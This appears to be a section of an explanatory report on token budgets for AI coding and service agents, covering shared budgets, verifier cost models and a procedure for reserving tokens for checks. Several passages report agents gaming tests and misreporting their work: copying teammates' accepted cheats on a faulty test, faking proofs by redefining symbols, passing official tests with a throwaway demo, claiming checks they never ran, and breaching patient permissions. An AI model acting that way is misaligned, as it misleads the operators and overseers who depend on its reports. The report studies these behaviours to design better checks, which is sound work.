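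The agents in PropensityBench were only told that they were short of computing resources. They could keep making tool calls after reading a message that they had one left. The messages also came from increasingly senior people and mentioned memory faults and unreliable data, so the results don't isolate the effect of a token limit.

"Cost" in these experiments usually means the organisation's money too. In one test message from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a procurement director orders an agent to buy from an uncertified supplier because "we need the savings this quarter", and promises to deal with the legal department. An agent that obeys may be deferring to a superior who has taken responsibility for the decision, which cannot happen when the only pressure is a countdown of tokens.

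A more important difference is that following the rules often meant failing the task. The train was too slow, the safe tool never worked, or the target was out of reach, much as in Claude's impossible coding tasks. By contrast, an agent with a small token budget can usually hand over partial work. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5 agent that left its task unfinished rather than break a rule when its team had run out of credits for its computing services. Taking another team's credits required approval from finance, and the official route to more credits was blocked, so the agent scaled its own services down to their safe minimum and recorded that someone needed to act. This is a single run, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a shortage doesn't force an agent to break a rule.

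Agents may also break rules for reasons unrelated to saving effort. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arranged care for patients. Runs that achieved everything the patient needed took 80 steps if they included a rule violation and 56 if they didn't. Harder cases probably explain part of that gap, but when the same model handled the same case, the run with a violation was still six steps longer on average. Agents typically first breached a patient's permission 42 per cent of the way through a run, well before they were running out of steps.

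How far the findings apply to another rule therefore depends on how much time or how many tokens the agent needs to follow it. Suppose the shop's operator requires the agent to run all the tests and forbids it to open customers' payment records. If the tests take 15,000 tokens, a tight limit gives the agent a direct reason to skip some of them, but no such reason to open the payment records unless they offer a quicker way to find the fault.

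## Sharing one budget among several agents

The operator of the online shop could move the tests from the agent that fixes the discount to a second agent that only checks the work. The second agent would have no edits to finish, so it would have less reason to skip a test. But it would still need tokens, and whether it gets them depends on how the two agents share the budget.

### One pot or several

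Docker's agent software supports both shared and separate budgets. A run-wide budget covers every agent in the run. The operator can also define named budgets, each shared only by the agents assigned to it. Docker recommends sharing to protect against overspending, because if every agent had its own budget, a run could multiply its limit by starting more agents.

Suppose the shop's operator allows 80,000 tokens in total. The coder normally needs 60,000 and the checker 15,000, as in the worked example.

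| What the agents need | One pot of 80,000 | Pots of 62,000 and 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 60,000, checker 15,000 | Both finish | Both finish |
| Coder 72,000, checker 15,000 | The checker runs out about halfway | The coder runs out before it finishes |
| Coder 50,000, checker 25,000 | Both finish | The checker runs out while 12,000 of the coder's tokens sit unused |

When the coder and checker share one budget, the coder uses it first, so any overrun leaves less for the checker. Overruns are likely if the coder plans as optimistically as the agents that Lin and colleagues tested.

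A separate budget reserves tokens for the checker, but it doesn't guarantee that the code gets checked. In Docker's software, the whole run stops permanently when any one budget runs out. If the coder used up its 62,000 tokens, the run would end before the checker had used any of its 18,000. To have the unfinished code checked, the operator would need a harness that stops only the coder.

*Concordat* (2026) describes another approach, in which an agent that hands over work also hands over part of its remaining token allowance, so that two agents can't spend the same tokens. (In an early version, an agent could increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount.) This reserves tokens for checking code only if the coder hands them over early, because few may be left once the code is finished.

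### Teams that emptied the pot

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave each team of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) 20 command runs to share. Each agent had sensible reasons for the runs it used, but all five teams overspent, using about three times the allowance. When Heng showed the agents a live count, four out of five teams still overspent. The overspending stopped only when the harness refused the 21st run.

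Refusing the extra runs didn't lower the teams' average progress on the task, though five runs are too few to show much. Heng mentions splitting the allowance into a quota for each agent as an alternative to a single enforced limit.

A much larger experiment shows how often a shared budget can run out. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared single customer-service agents with teams of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and a policy advisor. Each team shared one token budget per conversation, four times the amount that was enough for three-quarters of the single agent's conversations.

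Even so, the teams used up their shared budget in between 15 and 68 per cent of conversations, across 13 combinations of model and type of customer service. In every combination, these conversations succeeded less often than the others. For GPT-5 mini on telecom problems, 7 per cent of conversations succeeded when the budget ran out, compared with 79 per cent when it didn't. Harder cases probably explain part of this gap, since they use more tokens and are more likely to fail anyway.

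The teams did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations and tied in the other. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit in three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. The orchestrator also had to order database changes without seeing descriptions of the tools, which led to many faulty orders. The teams had a policy advisor but made no measurably fewer forbidden changes than the single agent.

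### When a verifier earns its share

The break-even formula for a single agent compares the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. When the total budget is fixed, a check also leaves fewer tokens for the agent doing the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) includes this reduction in a mathematical model of agents working in a chain.

In Anchan and Sen's model, an agent that does every step itself carries a growing history, which makes each new step more likely to fail. They call this loss the attention tax. A fresh agent avoids that problem but works from a summary that may leave out something it needs, a loss they call the handoff tax.

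Every step has the same token budget. The first agent can spend all of it on the work, but each later step has to pay for four things: a summary, the new agent's own work, a verifier and one retry. Suppose the work fails with probability *e*, the verifier catches a share *q* of the failures, and the retry fails with probability *r*. The step then still fails with probability

*e*(1 − *q*) + *eqr*

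Spending tokens on a verifier and a retry lowers the failure rate if the agent would fail more often by spending those tokens on its own work instead.

For example, each step might have 80,000 tokens:

| Use of the tokens | Without a verifier | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The agent's own work | 75,000 | 30,000 |
| Verifier | 0 | 15,000 |
| One retry | 0 | 30,000 |

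Suppose an agent without a verifier fails 20 per cent of the time, a verifier catches 75 per cent of failures, and a retry fails as often as a first attempt. If cutting the agent's own work to 30,000 tokens raises its failure rate to 30 per cent, the verifier and retry bring the final rate down to about 14 per cent, which is better than having no verifier. If the cut raises the agent's failure rate to 45 per cent, the final rate is about 26 per cent, which is worse than having no verifier.

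The break-even point is a failure rate of about 38 per cent. It falls to about 26 per cent if the verifier catches only 29 per cent of failures, the rate that Jin and colleagues' figures imply for models checking their own answers. A verifier is therefore most likely to be worth its share of the budget when the working agent has tokens to spare, like the search agents that stopped with most of their budget unused.

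The model sets aside tokens for every retry, whether or not the agent needs one. In the first case, fewer than a quarter of steps would use them. With a shared budget, the unused tokens could go to other steps, so verification would take fewer tokens than in the model. However, a run of failures could then use up the budget.

The result depends on several other assumptions:

- Steps fail independently, and the task succeeds only if every step does.
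- A longer history never makes a step more reliable, and extra tokens never make it less reliable.
- A summary is never better than the full history, except that it is shorter.
- The verifier never turns correct work into incorrect work, and checking doesn't change how much a summary loses.

The assumption about extra tokens may not hold, since higher effort sometimes made an agent stick to a wrong approach in Geng and Liu's legal tasks. The catch rate *q* must also account for mistakes that the worker and the verifier share. Anchan and Sen suggest that a verifier with a fresh context will share fewer of these mistakes than an agent rechecking its own work, but they haven't tested this.

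One experiment tested whether fresh agents help. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, kept a running balance through ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with 100 ledgers of each length. A single agent got the final balance right in 49, 4 and 0 ledgers, respectively. A chain of agents that each handled five transactions got 64, 18 and 10 right, but generated about twice as many tokens on the shortest ledgers, mostly for handoff notes. The chain had no verifier, so the experiment supports the theoretical model's account of long histories but doesn't test its condition for verification.

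### Bargaining over time to run tests

Agents with separate jobs may have to compete for a shared resource. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, had five coding agents share one machine while each rebuilt a different program from its executable file and documentation. An agent needed a slot on the machine to run the original program or to compile and test its own code. Each agent had a private deadline of 10 to 25 minutes, and waiting for a slot counted towards it.

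The agents bid for slots with credits, usually starting with 1,000. They could exchange private messages before voting on the order and length of the slots. They were instructed to decide mainly by price, but they added rules of their own. The most common rule, letting the shortest job go first, came up in 14 to 50 per cent of negotiation rounds, depending on the model. One agent suggested settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule.

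Newer, larger models also traded favours, formed alliances and protected their reputations. Claude Opus 5 showed concern for its reputation in 30 per cent of rounds, while the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. GLM-5.3 agents formed alliances in 27 per cent of rounds when they could remember earlier rounds, and in none when they couldn't. Some alliances excluded other agents. These percentages are approximate because language models classified the rounds.

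Agents bid differently when they were short of time or credits. On the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadlines bid an average of 101 credits, compared with 46 for agents with more time. By the third task the pattern had reversed, with agents close to their deadlines bidding 70 and the others 225. Kumar and colleagues think the agents had become better at recognising when they had too little time left to finish. When one GLM-5.3 agent started with 500 extra credits, it won 45 per cent of rounds while it still had most of them, but only 11 per cent once it had less than a third left.

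These habits could help or hinder agents in checking their work. One agent accepted a later slot so that it could "bank the goodwill" for a longer session of building and testing. But letting the shortest job go first sends long test runs to the back of the queue, where a deadline is more likely to cut them off. The effect on checking is an inference, since the researchers didn't report how often agents tested their code.

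The effect of the agents' rules on the quality of their work is unknown. No model completed any program in the first set of tasks, which are so hard that the best model on the public leaderboard fully solves only 4.5 per cent of them. Kumar and colleagues recorded partial progress and missed deadlines but didn't establish whether the rules improved or worsened either. That would have required comparing the bargaining agents with agents whose slots were assigned by a central scheduler.

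### How an accepted shortcut spreads

Agents on a team often read each other's work, so one agent can copy another's shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments, most with GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They were told not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

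When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time.

Rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The record still showed them how to pass the test. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, and 82 per cent did when it was marked as accepted.

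Handing the work to a fresh agent mostly stopped cheating from carrying over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record. A handoff can evidently lose bad examples along with other information.

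According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a Google DeepMind experiment on writing mathematical proofs found it could redefine the symbols in an unproven conjecture to make it trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fakes. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

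In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated on coding tests, then gave the models' passing programs to other agents as examples. Given ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 per cent. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in about 25 per cent of cases.

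Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Anchan and Sen's model doesn't account for these wrong rejections. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that a program had passed its tests. Hollnagel describes people similarly skipping a check that someone else has already made.

Cheating can also affect how a team divides its work. Hu and colleagues asked coordinating agents to get tasks solved correctly at low cost. Several of them chose a cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, probably because the cheating coder had passed more tests. A coordinator that allocated tokens this way would give more of the shared budget to the cheating coder, even though its work most needed checking.

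None of these experiments on cheating tested budget pressure. Vaid allowed every agent up to 20 tool calls and never varied the limit. Honest agents also could not pass the faulty test, as in Claude's impossible coding tasks.

To test whether budget pressure helps shortcuts spread, researchers would need tasks whose honest solution uses more tokens than the shortcut. Some teams would share a large budget and others a small one. Within each group, some teams would see a shared record that includes an accepted shortcut, and the rest would see only honest work. If a small budget increased cheating much more among agents that had seen the shortcut than among those that hadn't, that would suggest budget pressure does help shortcuts spread. The researchers could also divide the budget into separate shares for half the teams, keeping the total the same, then count how many checks each checker completed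 and how many shortcuts it caught.

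## Setting a budget that leaves room for checks

Operators need to limit what agents spend, as the runaway loops in Khan's catalogue show, but the limit can leave enough tokens for checks. The six steps below set such a limit for the agent in the online shop. Experiments support several of the steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

### Step 1: Sort tasks by what an error would cost

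The operator needs a rough estimate of the loss from an undetected error before choosing a budget cap, because that loss determines which checks are worth paying for. For the shop, an estimate with three groups might be enough.

| Task | Loss per escaped error | Checks to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting an internal note | Under $1 | None |
| Rewording a product page | About $5 | The agent's own check |
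| Changing prices, refunds or customer data | $50 or more | The agent's own check, plus a full test run that the agent can't skip |

It is easy to sort by difficulty instead. But a one-line change to the pricing code is easy, and it could overcharge every customer.

A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent needs for it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from eight models on 500 SWE-bench tasks, which experts had sorted by how long a developer would take. About 7 per cent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

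### Step 2: Record what work and checks use without a budget

Anthropic advises operators to run a representative sample of tasks with no task budget and record how many tokens each one uses. This count excludes the history that the harness resends, as the task-budget countdown does. The sample runs still need a hard cap, set far above what any plausible run would use, in case an agent gets stuck in a loop.

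Operators should also count the tokens for checks separately, a step missing from Anthropic's advice. A cap of 60,000 tokens would remove the shop's whole check, but an operator who knew only that an average run used 75,000 might see the cap as a modest saving of 20 per cent.

Separating checks from other work takes some judgment. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into phases and found that validation took 16.6 per cent of the rounds (a round is one model response and the tool call that follows). Another 9.5 per cent went to a closing phase that mixed final checks with tidying up and writing the summary.

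The sample should use requests as employees write them. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs in which the model Kimi K3 attempted five coding tasks from descriptions with different amounts of detail. Cutting a full specification to a short user story raised the cost by 29.7 per cent, with no clear change in how often the agent succeeded. An operator who samples only carefully written requests will therefore set the cap too low for vague ones.

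The sample may also show that the agent skips its final tests even when its budget is unlimited. A larger budget won't fix that, so the operator will have to rely on step 4.

### Step 3: Start near the 99th percentile

Anthropic suggests that operators start with a budget at the 99th percentile of recorded spending, the amount that 99 per cent of tasks stay within, then try higher and lower budgets to see how the agent's behaviour changes.

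Setting the cap at the average run's token use can cut off many ordinary runs. Suppose the shop's operator records 100 runs that average 75,000 tokens, and each ends with a check that uses 15,000.

| Runs | Tokens for work | Tokens for work and check | Effect of a 75,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35,000 | 50,000 | None |
| 20 | 50,000 | 65,000 | None |
| 15 | 70,000 | 85,000 | Ends the check a third of the way through |
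| 10 | 100,000 | 115,000 | Ends the work early |
| 4 | 160,000 | 175,000 | Ends the work early |
| 1 | 560,000 | 575,000 | Ends the work early |

With the cap at the average, 30 of the 100 runs don't complete their check. Fifteen of those finish the work before they reach the cap, and they are probably the most dangerous because their code looks complete. A cap at the 99th percentile, 175,000 tokens, stops only the longest run, which may well be stuck.

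The higher cap is more than twice the lower one, but it doesn't double the bill because most runs never reach it. At $10 per million tokens, the 100 runs cost $60.50 with the lower cap and $71.00 with the higher one. For the extra $10.50, the operator gets 14 more finished pieces of work and 29 more complete checks. In the earlier example, each check prevented an average loss of $7.50, so the added checks on the 15 runs that had already finished their work under the lower cap would prevent about $112 in losses.

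Real usage can be even more uneven. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent sessions, measured how much new text each step added to the model's input. With Claude, the average was about 8,500 tokens. At least 90 per cent of steps added fewer than that, but the 99th percentile was about 232,000.

A small sample of runs can easily miss the expensive ones. A sample of 30 has only a 26 per cent chance of including any of the most expensive 1 per cent, and it takes about 300 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent. An operator with data from only a few runs should set the initial budget well above the cost of the most expensive one.

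Smékal offers a cheaper way to estimate the cost of a new task. He combined data from four tasks with a single 11-cent trial run of a fifth, and predicted the fifth task's average cost at other levels of detail and effort. The typical error was 36 per cent. Multiplying the predictions by 1.9 was enough to cover the true average in 90 per cent of cases. Individual runs vary around that average, so a hard cap needs to be higher still.

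### Step 4: Pay for essential checks separately

To keep the work from using up the tokens meant for checks, the operator can have the harness run the essential checks after the agent hands over its work, or assign those checks to a separate verifier with its own tokens.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that accepts work only if it passes an independent check, and ignores the agent's claim to have finished. The agent can't edit the check. The check also has its own time limit, so a slow agent doesn't use up the time for checking.

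*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on who should do the checking. It compares 17 ways of organising checks, using seven coding models on selected tasks from SWE-bench and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. The table shows the range of average results for four approaches, compared with the same agents without them.

| Approach | Terminal-Bench: change in tasks solved (points) | Terminal-Bench: cost | SWE-bench: change in tasks solved (points) | SWE-bench: cost |
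|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to check, given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Review by a separate, cheaper model | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

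The separate reviewer improved results at least as much as having the agent recheck its own work, and cost much less. It started with a fresh context and could run the program but not change it. In one task, an agent had translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation had passed the agent's own tests. The reviewer tried a sum that came out negative and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one didn't. The agent fixed the fault, and the program passed the benchmark's tests.

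Zhang and colleagues also tried rejecting the agent's work earlier, to leave more time for checking and repair. The average gain rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench. This supports setting resources aside for checks, although the study didn't test tight token budgets.

An operator who reserves tokens only for the check may find a fault and have no tokens left to repair it. In one of the study's runs, the reviewer confirmed a real fault, but the 45-minute limit ended the run before the agent repaired it. In the shop, the reserve should therefore cover both the 15,000-token check and a 30,000-token repair.

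### Step 5: Decide what happens at the limit

An agent that reaches its limit can either pause and ask for a higher one or hand over what it has. Pausing suits work on prices or refunds, where releasing untested code could be expensive. It is less useful overnight, when nobody is there to answer, or for an internal note that someone will read anyway.

If the agent hands the task over, the operator needs a list of what it didn't check. *AGENTPERF02-BP01 Design efficient reasoning pipelines*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, similarly recommends returning a partial answer with the gaps marked. It also advises operators to record why each run ended.

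Writing the list also takes tokens or time, so the harness has to stop the work before the limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness reserves part of the run's time for this. With a one-hour limit and a five-minute reserve, the agent has to stop work after 55 minutes and can use the last five to write its handover. The check has an additional time limit, which in their software equals the main one, so a "one-hour" run could take two hours.

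The harness should compile the list from its own record, because an agent may claim checks it didn't make. For the shop, the list might look like this:

- **Discount test:** passed after the last edit.
- **Full test suite:** not run since the refund code changed.
- **Payment test:** could not run because the test server was down.

A single label such as "not passed" would hide the difference between a test that failed and one that never ran. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish the two because a failed test means the work needs repair, while the operator learns nothing about the work from a broken checker.

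### Step 6: Cut waste before checks

If the agent still costs too much, the operator should look for savings that don't reduce useful checking. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) shows why this is harder than cutting the largest expense. It studied 200 runs in which agents searched open-source programs for security flaws and tried to build an input that would trigger one. Locating and understanding code took 43.1 per cent of the tokens.

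But some reading is also a form of checking. An agent may search a file to find a function, or to test its theory about where the flaw is. Lu and Chen labelled each step by its purpose, but their first labels often miscategorised reading done to test a theory. Correcting this lowered the share for locating and understanding code from 55.8 to 43.1 per cent, and raised the share for reasoning about flaws and how to trigger them from 4.8 to 17.3 per cent. An operator who treated all file reading as waste would have cut some of that reasoning too.

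Products that promise savings can also fail to deliver them. Lu and Chen tested four methods, including one that compresses the agent's history and one that suggests likely flaws. They made 160 comparisons between aided and unaided runs on the same task. In only 39 of them, both runs succeeded and the aided run cost less. All four methods raised the total cost for one agent, OpenCode, by 18 to 31 per cent. With another agent, Codex, the method that suggests flaws cut the main model's cost by 39 per cent, but producing the suggestions cost enough to raise the total by 15 per cent. Each combination ran only once per task, so some of these differences are due to chance.

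Lu and Chen then built a tool that returns related pieces of code together and saves what the agent has learned about them, so the agent doesn't need to reread them. On 20 tasks, this cut costs by 18.0 per cent for Codex and 23.7 per cent for OpenCode without lowering their success rates. A similar saving on the shop's 60,000-token task would free between 10,800 and 14,200 tokens, nearly enough for the check.

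Repeated work is a good place to look for savings. Bai and colleagues found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, it went back to view and edit the same files more often in its most expensive runs. Those runs were no more accurate than cheaper ones. Stopping hopeless runs early can also save money, and so can clearer requests. In Smékal's experiment, the most useful section of a specification was a list of concrete cases the program had to handle. Without it, the agent took 7 per cent more turns.

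### AWS's rules for stopping and rechecking

Much of this procedure matches AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, which recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, all enforced outside the agent. When total spending nears the daily limit, the system should slow new work before it stops anything. This would avoid the problem of monthly limits cutting off an agent in the middle of a small job.

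AWS is less consistent about when an agent should stop. One of its pages lists the agent's confidence as a possible reason to end a task. AWS's *AGENTCOST01-BP01 Use the reflection pattern to design efficient agent reasoning loops* instead tells operators to rely on measured quality rather than the agent's reported confidence. Relying on measured quality is safer, since models often accept their own wrong answers. A passing test is a better reason to stop than either, provided the test covers what matters.

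AWS also gives conflicting advice about caps that agents rarely reach. The page on reasoning pipelines says to tighten them, while AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* says to loosen limits that never take effect. Neither change is usually needed to leave room for checks, because a cap that ordinary runs never reach doesn't limit their checks and still stops a runaway run.

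AWS's advice differs most from step 4 in recommending selective rechecks. A small model or simple rule scores the first result, and the agent does a full review only if the score is low. AWS gives no figures for how well this works, but the worked example shows when it could work.

Suppose scoring costs one cent and flags 60 per cent of wrong results and 20 per cent of correct ones. Over 1,000 runs, the three policies compare as follows:

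| | No checks | Check flagged runs only | Check every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of scoring, checks and repairs | $0 | $79 | $195 |
| Escaped errors | 200 | 110 | 50 |

Selective checking has the lowest total cost only if an escaped error costs between about $0.88 and $1.93. Below that range, it costs least to skip the check, and above it, to check every run. If the check used 300,000 tokens instead of 15,000, the range would be about $10 to $36. AWS's approach therefore makes most sense for expensive checks on work where mistakes do moderate harm, and would be a poor choice for the shop's refunds.

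### Testing the budget

To test whether a budget reduces checking, the operator should have the harness randomly assign one of two budgets to each new task. If managers chose the budgets, they would probably give harder tasks the larger one, and the comparison would mix the effect of difficulty with the effect of the budget. The model, effort level and instructions should be the same in both groups.

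The main measure could be the share of runs in which the agent tested its work after the last edit. The operator should take this from the logs, not from the agent's summary, and decide what counts as a check before the test begins, because the definition can change the result a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found that 8.7 per cent of Qwen3.8-Max's edits were followed by a recognised check before the next edit. Including checks in the same turn as the edit raised the figure to 16.5 per cent.

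Suppose 90 per cent of runs with the large budget include a final test, and the operator wants to know if the small budget lowers this to 80 per cent. The number of runs needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

or about 200. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if the budgets make no difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of this size. At 75 cents a run, the 400 runs would cost about $300. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90 to 85 per cent, would take nearly 700 runs per group.

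The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so 200 different tasks are better than ten tasks repeated 20 times. The operator should also keep the runs that hit the cap, because excluding them as unfinished would remove the runs that the budget harmed most.

The operator needs to measure escaped errors as well as count checks, because the lost checks may have been useless. For example, someone who doesn't know the budget could review the finished work. Measuring escaped errors takes far more runs than counting checks. In the worked example, a fall in checking from 90 to 80 per cent would raise the share of runs with an escaped error only from 6.5 to 8 per cent, and detecting that rise would take about 4,700 runs per group.

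Planting a known fault in every task, such as a mistake in half-finished refund code given to the agent, makes the test more practical. If the check still catches 75 per cent of faults, the same drop in checking would raise the share of faults missed from 32.5 to 40 per cent, and about 640 runs per group would be enough to detect the difference.

If the harness already runs every essential check, the number of those checks in the log won't fall. The operator should then count the agent's own checks separately and look mainly at errors that the checks missed.

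### Do reserved checks cost too much?

Checking can use a large share of the budget. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured a team of software development agents and found that code review used an average of 59.4 per cent of the tokens across 30 tasks. But this phase alternated between one agent reviewing the code and another revising it, so the figure includes repairs as well as checks.

Zhang and colleagues found that review can be much cheaper. Their separate reviewer and the revisions it prompted added at most 25 per cent to the average cost on Terminal-Bench and 4 per cent on SWE-bench. New input to the reviewer's model was priced at about a sixth of the rate for the most expensive models it reviewed. Showing the reviewer the agent's whole history raised the reviewer's cost by 29 to 43 per cent without consistently improving results, so showing it the request and the changes is usually enough.

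A reserve also costs less on average than its size suggests. Setting aside 45,000 tokens for the shop's check and repair raises the maximum cost of a run by 45 cents but the average cost by only 19.5 cents, because most runs need no repair. The objection does hold for tasks in the lowest group from step 1, and it can hold when the total budget is fixed, as in Anchan and Sen's model.

### Do agents check for show?

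An agent can make many checks that catch little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that agents ran their newly written tests more often on problems they failed to solve. An agent that is stuck has good reason to keep testing, so the extra runs may have served a purpose, but a high number of test runs is not a sign of success. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted software development, describes an experiment in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the outcome. Many of the tests mainly displayed what the program was doing and didn't state the correct result.

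Agents given a fixed set of tests can also pass them without doing the task. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a software library, a collection of code for other programs to use. When they could run the official tests as they worked, they put the tested behaviour in a throwaway demo that passed, and the library was missing or unused. Operators should therefore keep some of the reserved checks hidden from the agent.

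The operator's own checks can also be worthless. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined automatic checks they had already reviewed and released, and found 47 that could pass when the thing they were meant to examine was missing. One looked for invented legal citations, but only in the law reports on its reference list, so it missed invented cases attributed to any others.

After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired these checks, the checks rejected all 171 ruined pieces of work in a test. But when the researchers tried a new kind of damage, such as a contract with all its headings but no text beneath them, the checks accepted 14 of 60 ruined pieces, or 23 per cent. The perfect score in the first test had shown only that the checks could catch the kinds of damage used to improve them.

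An operator can test checks on a small scale by planting faults in finished work and counting how many each check catches, varying the kinds of fault from time to time. A check that misses most of them needs fixing before the operator spends more tokens on it.
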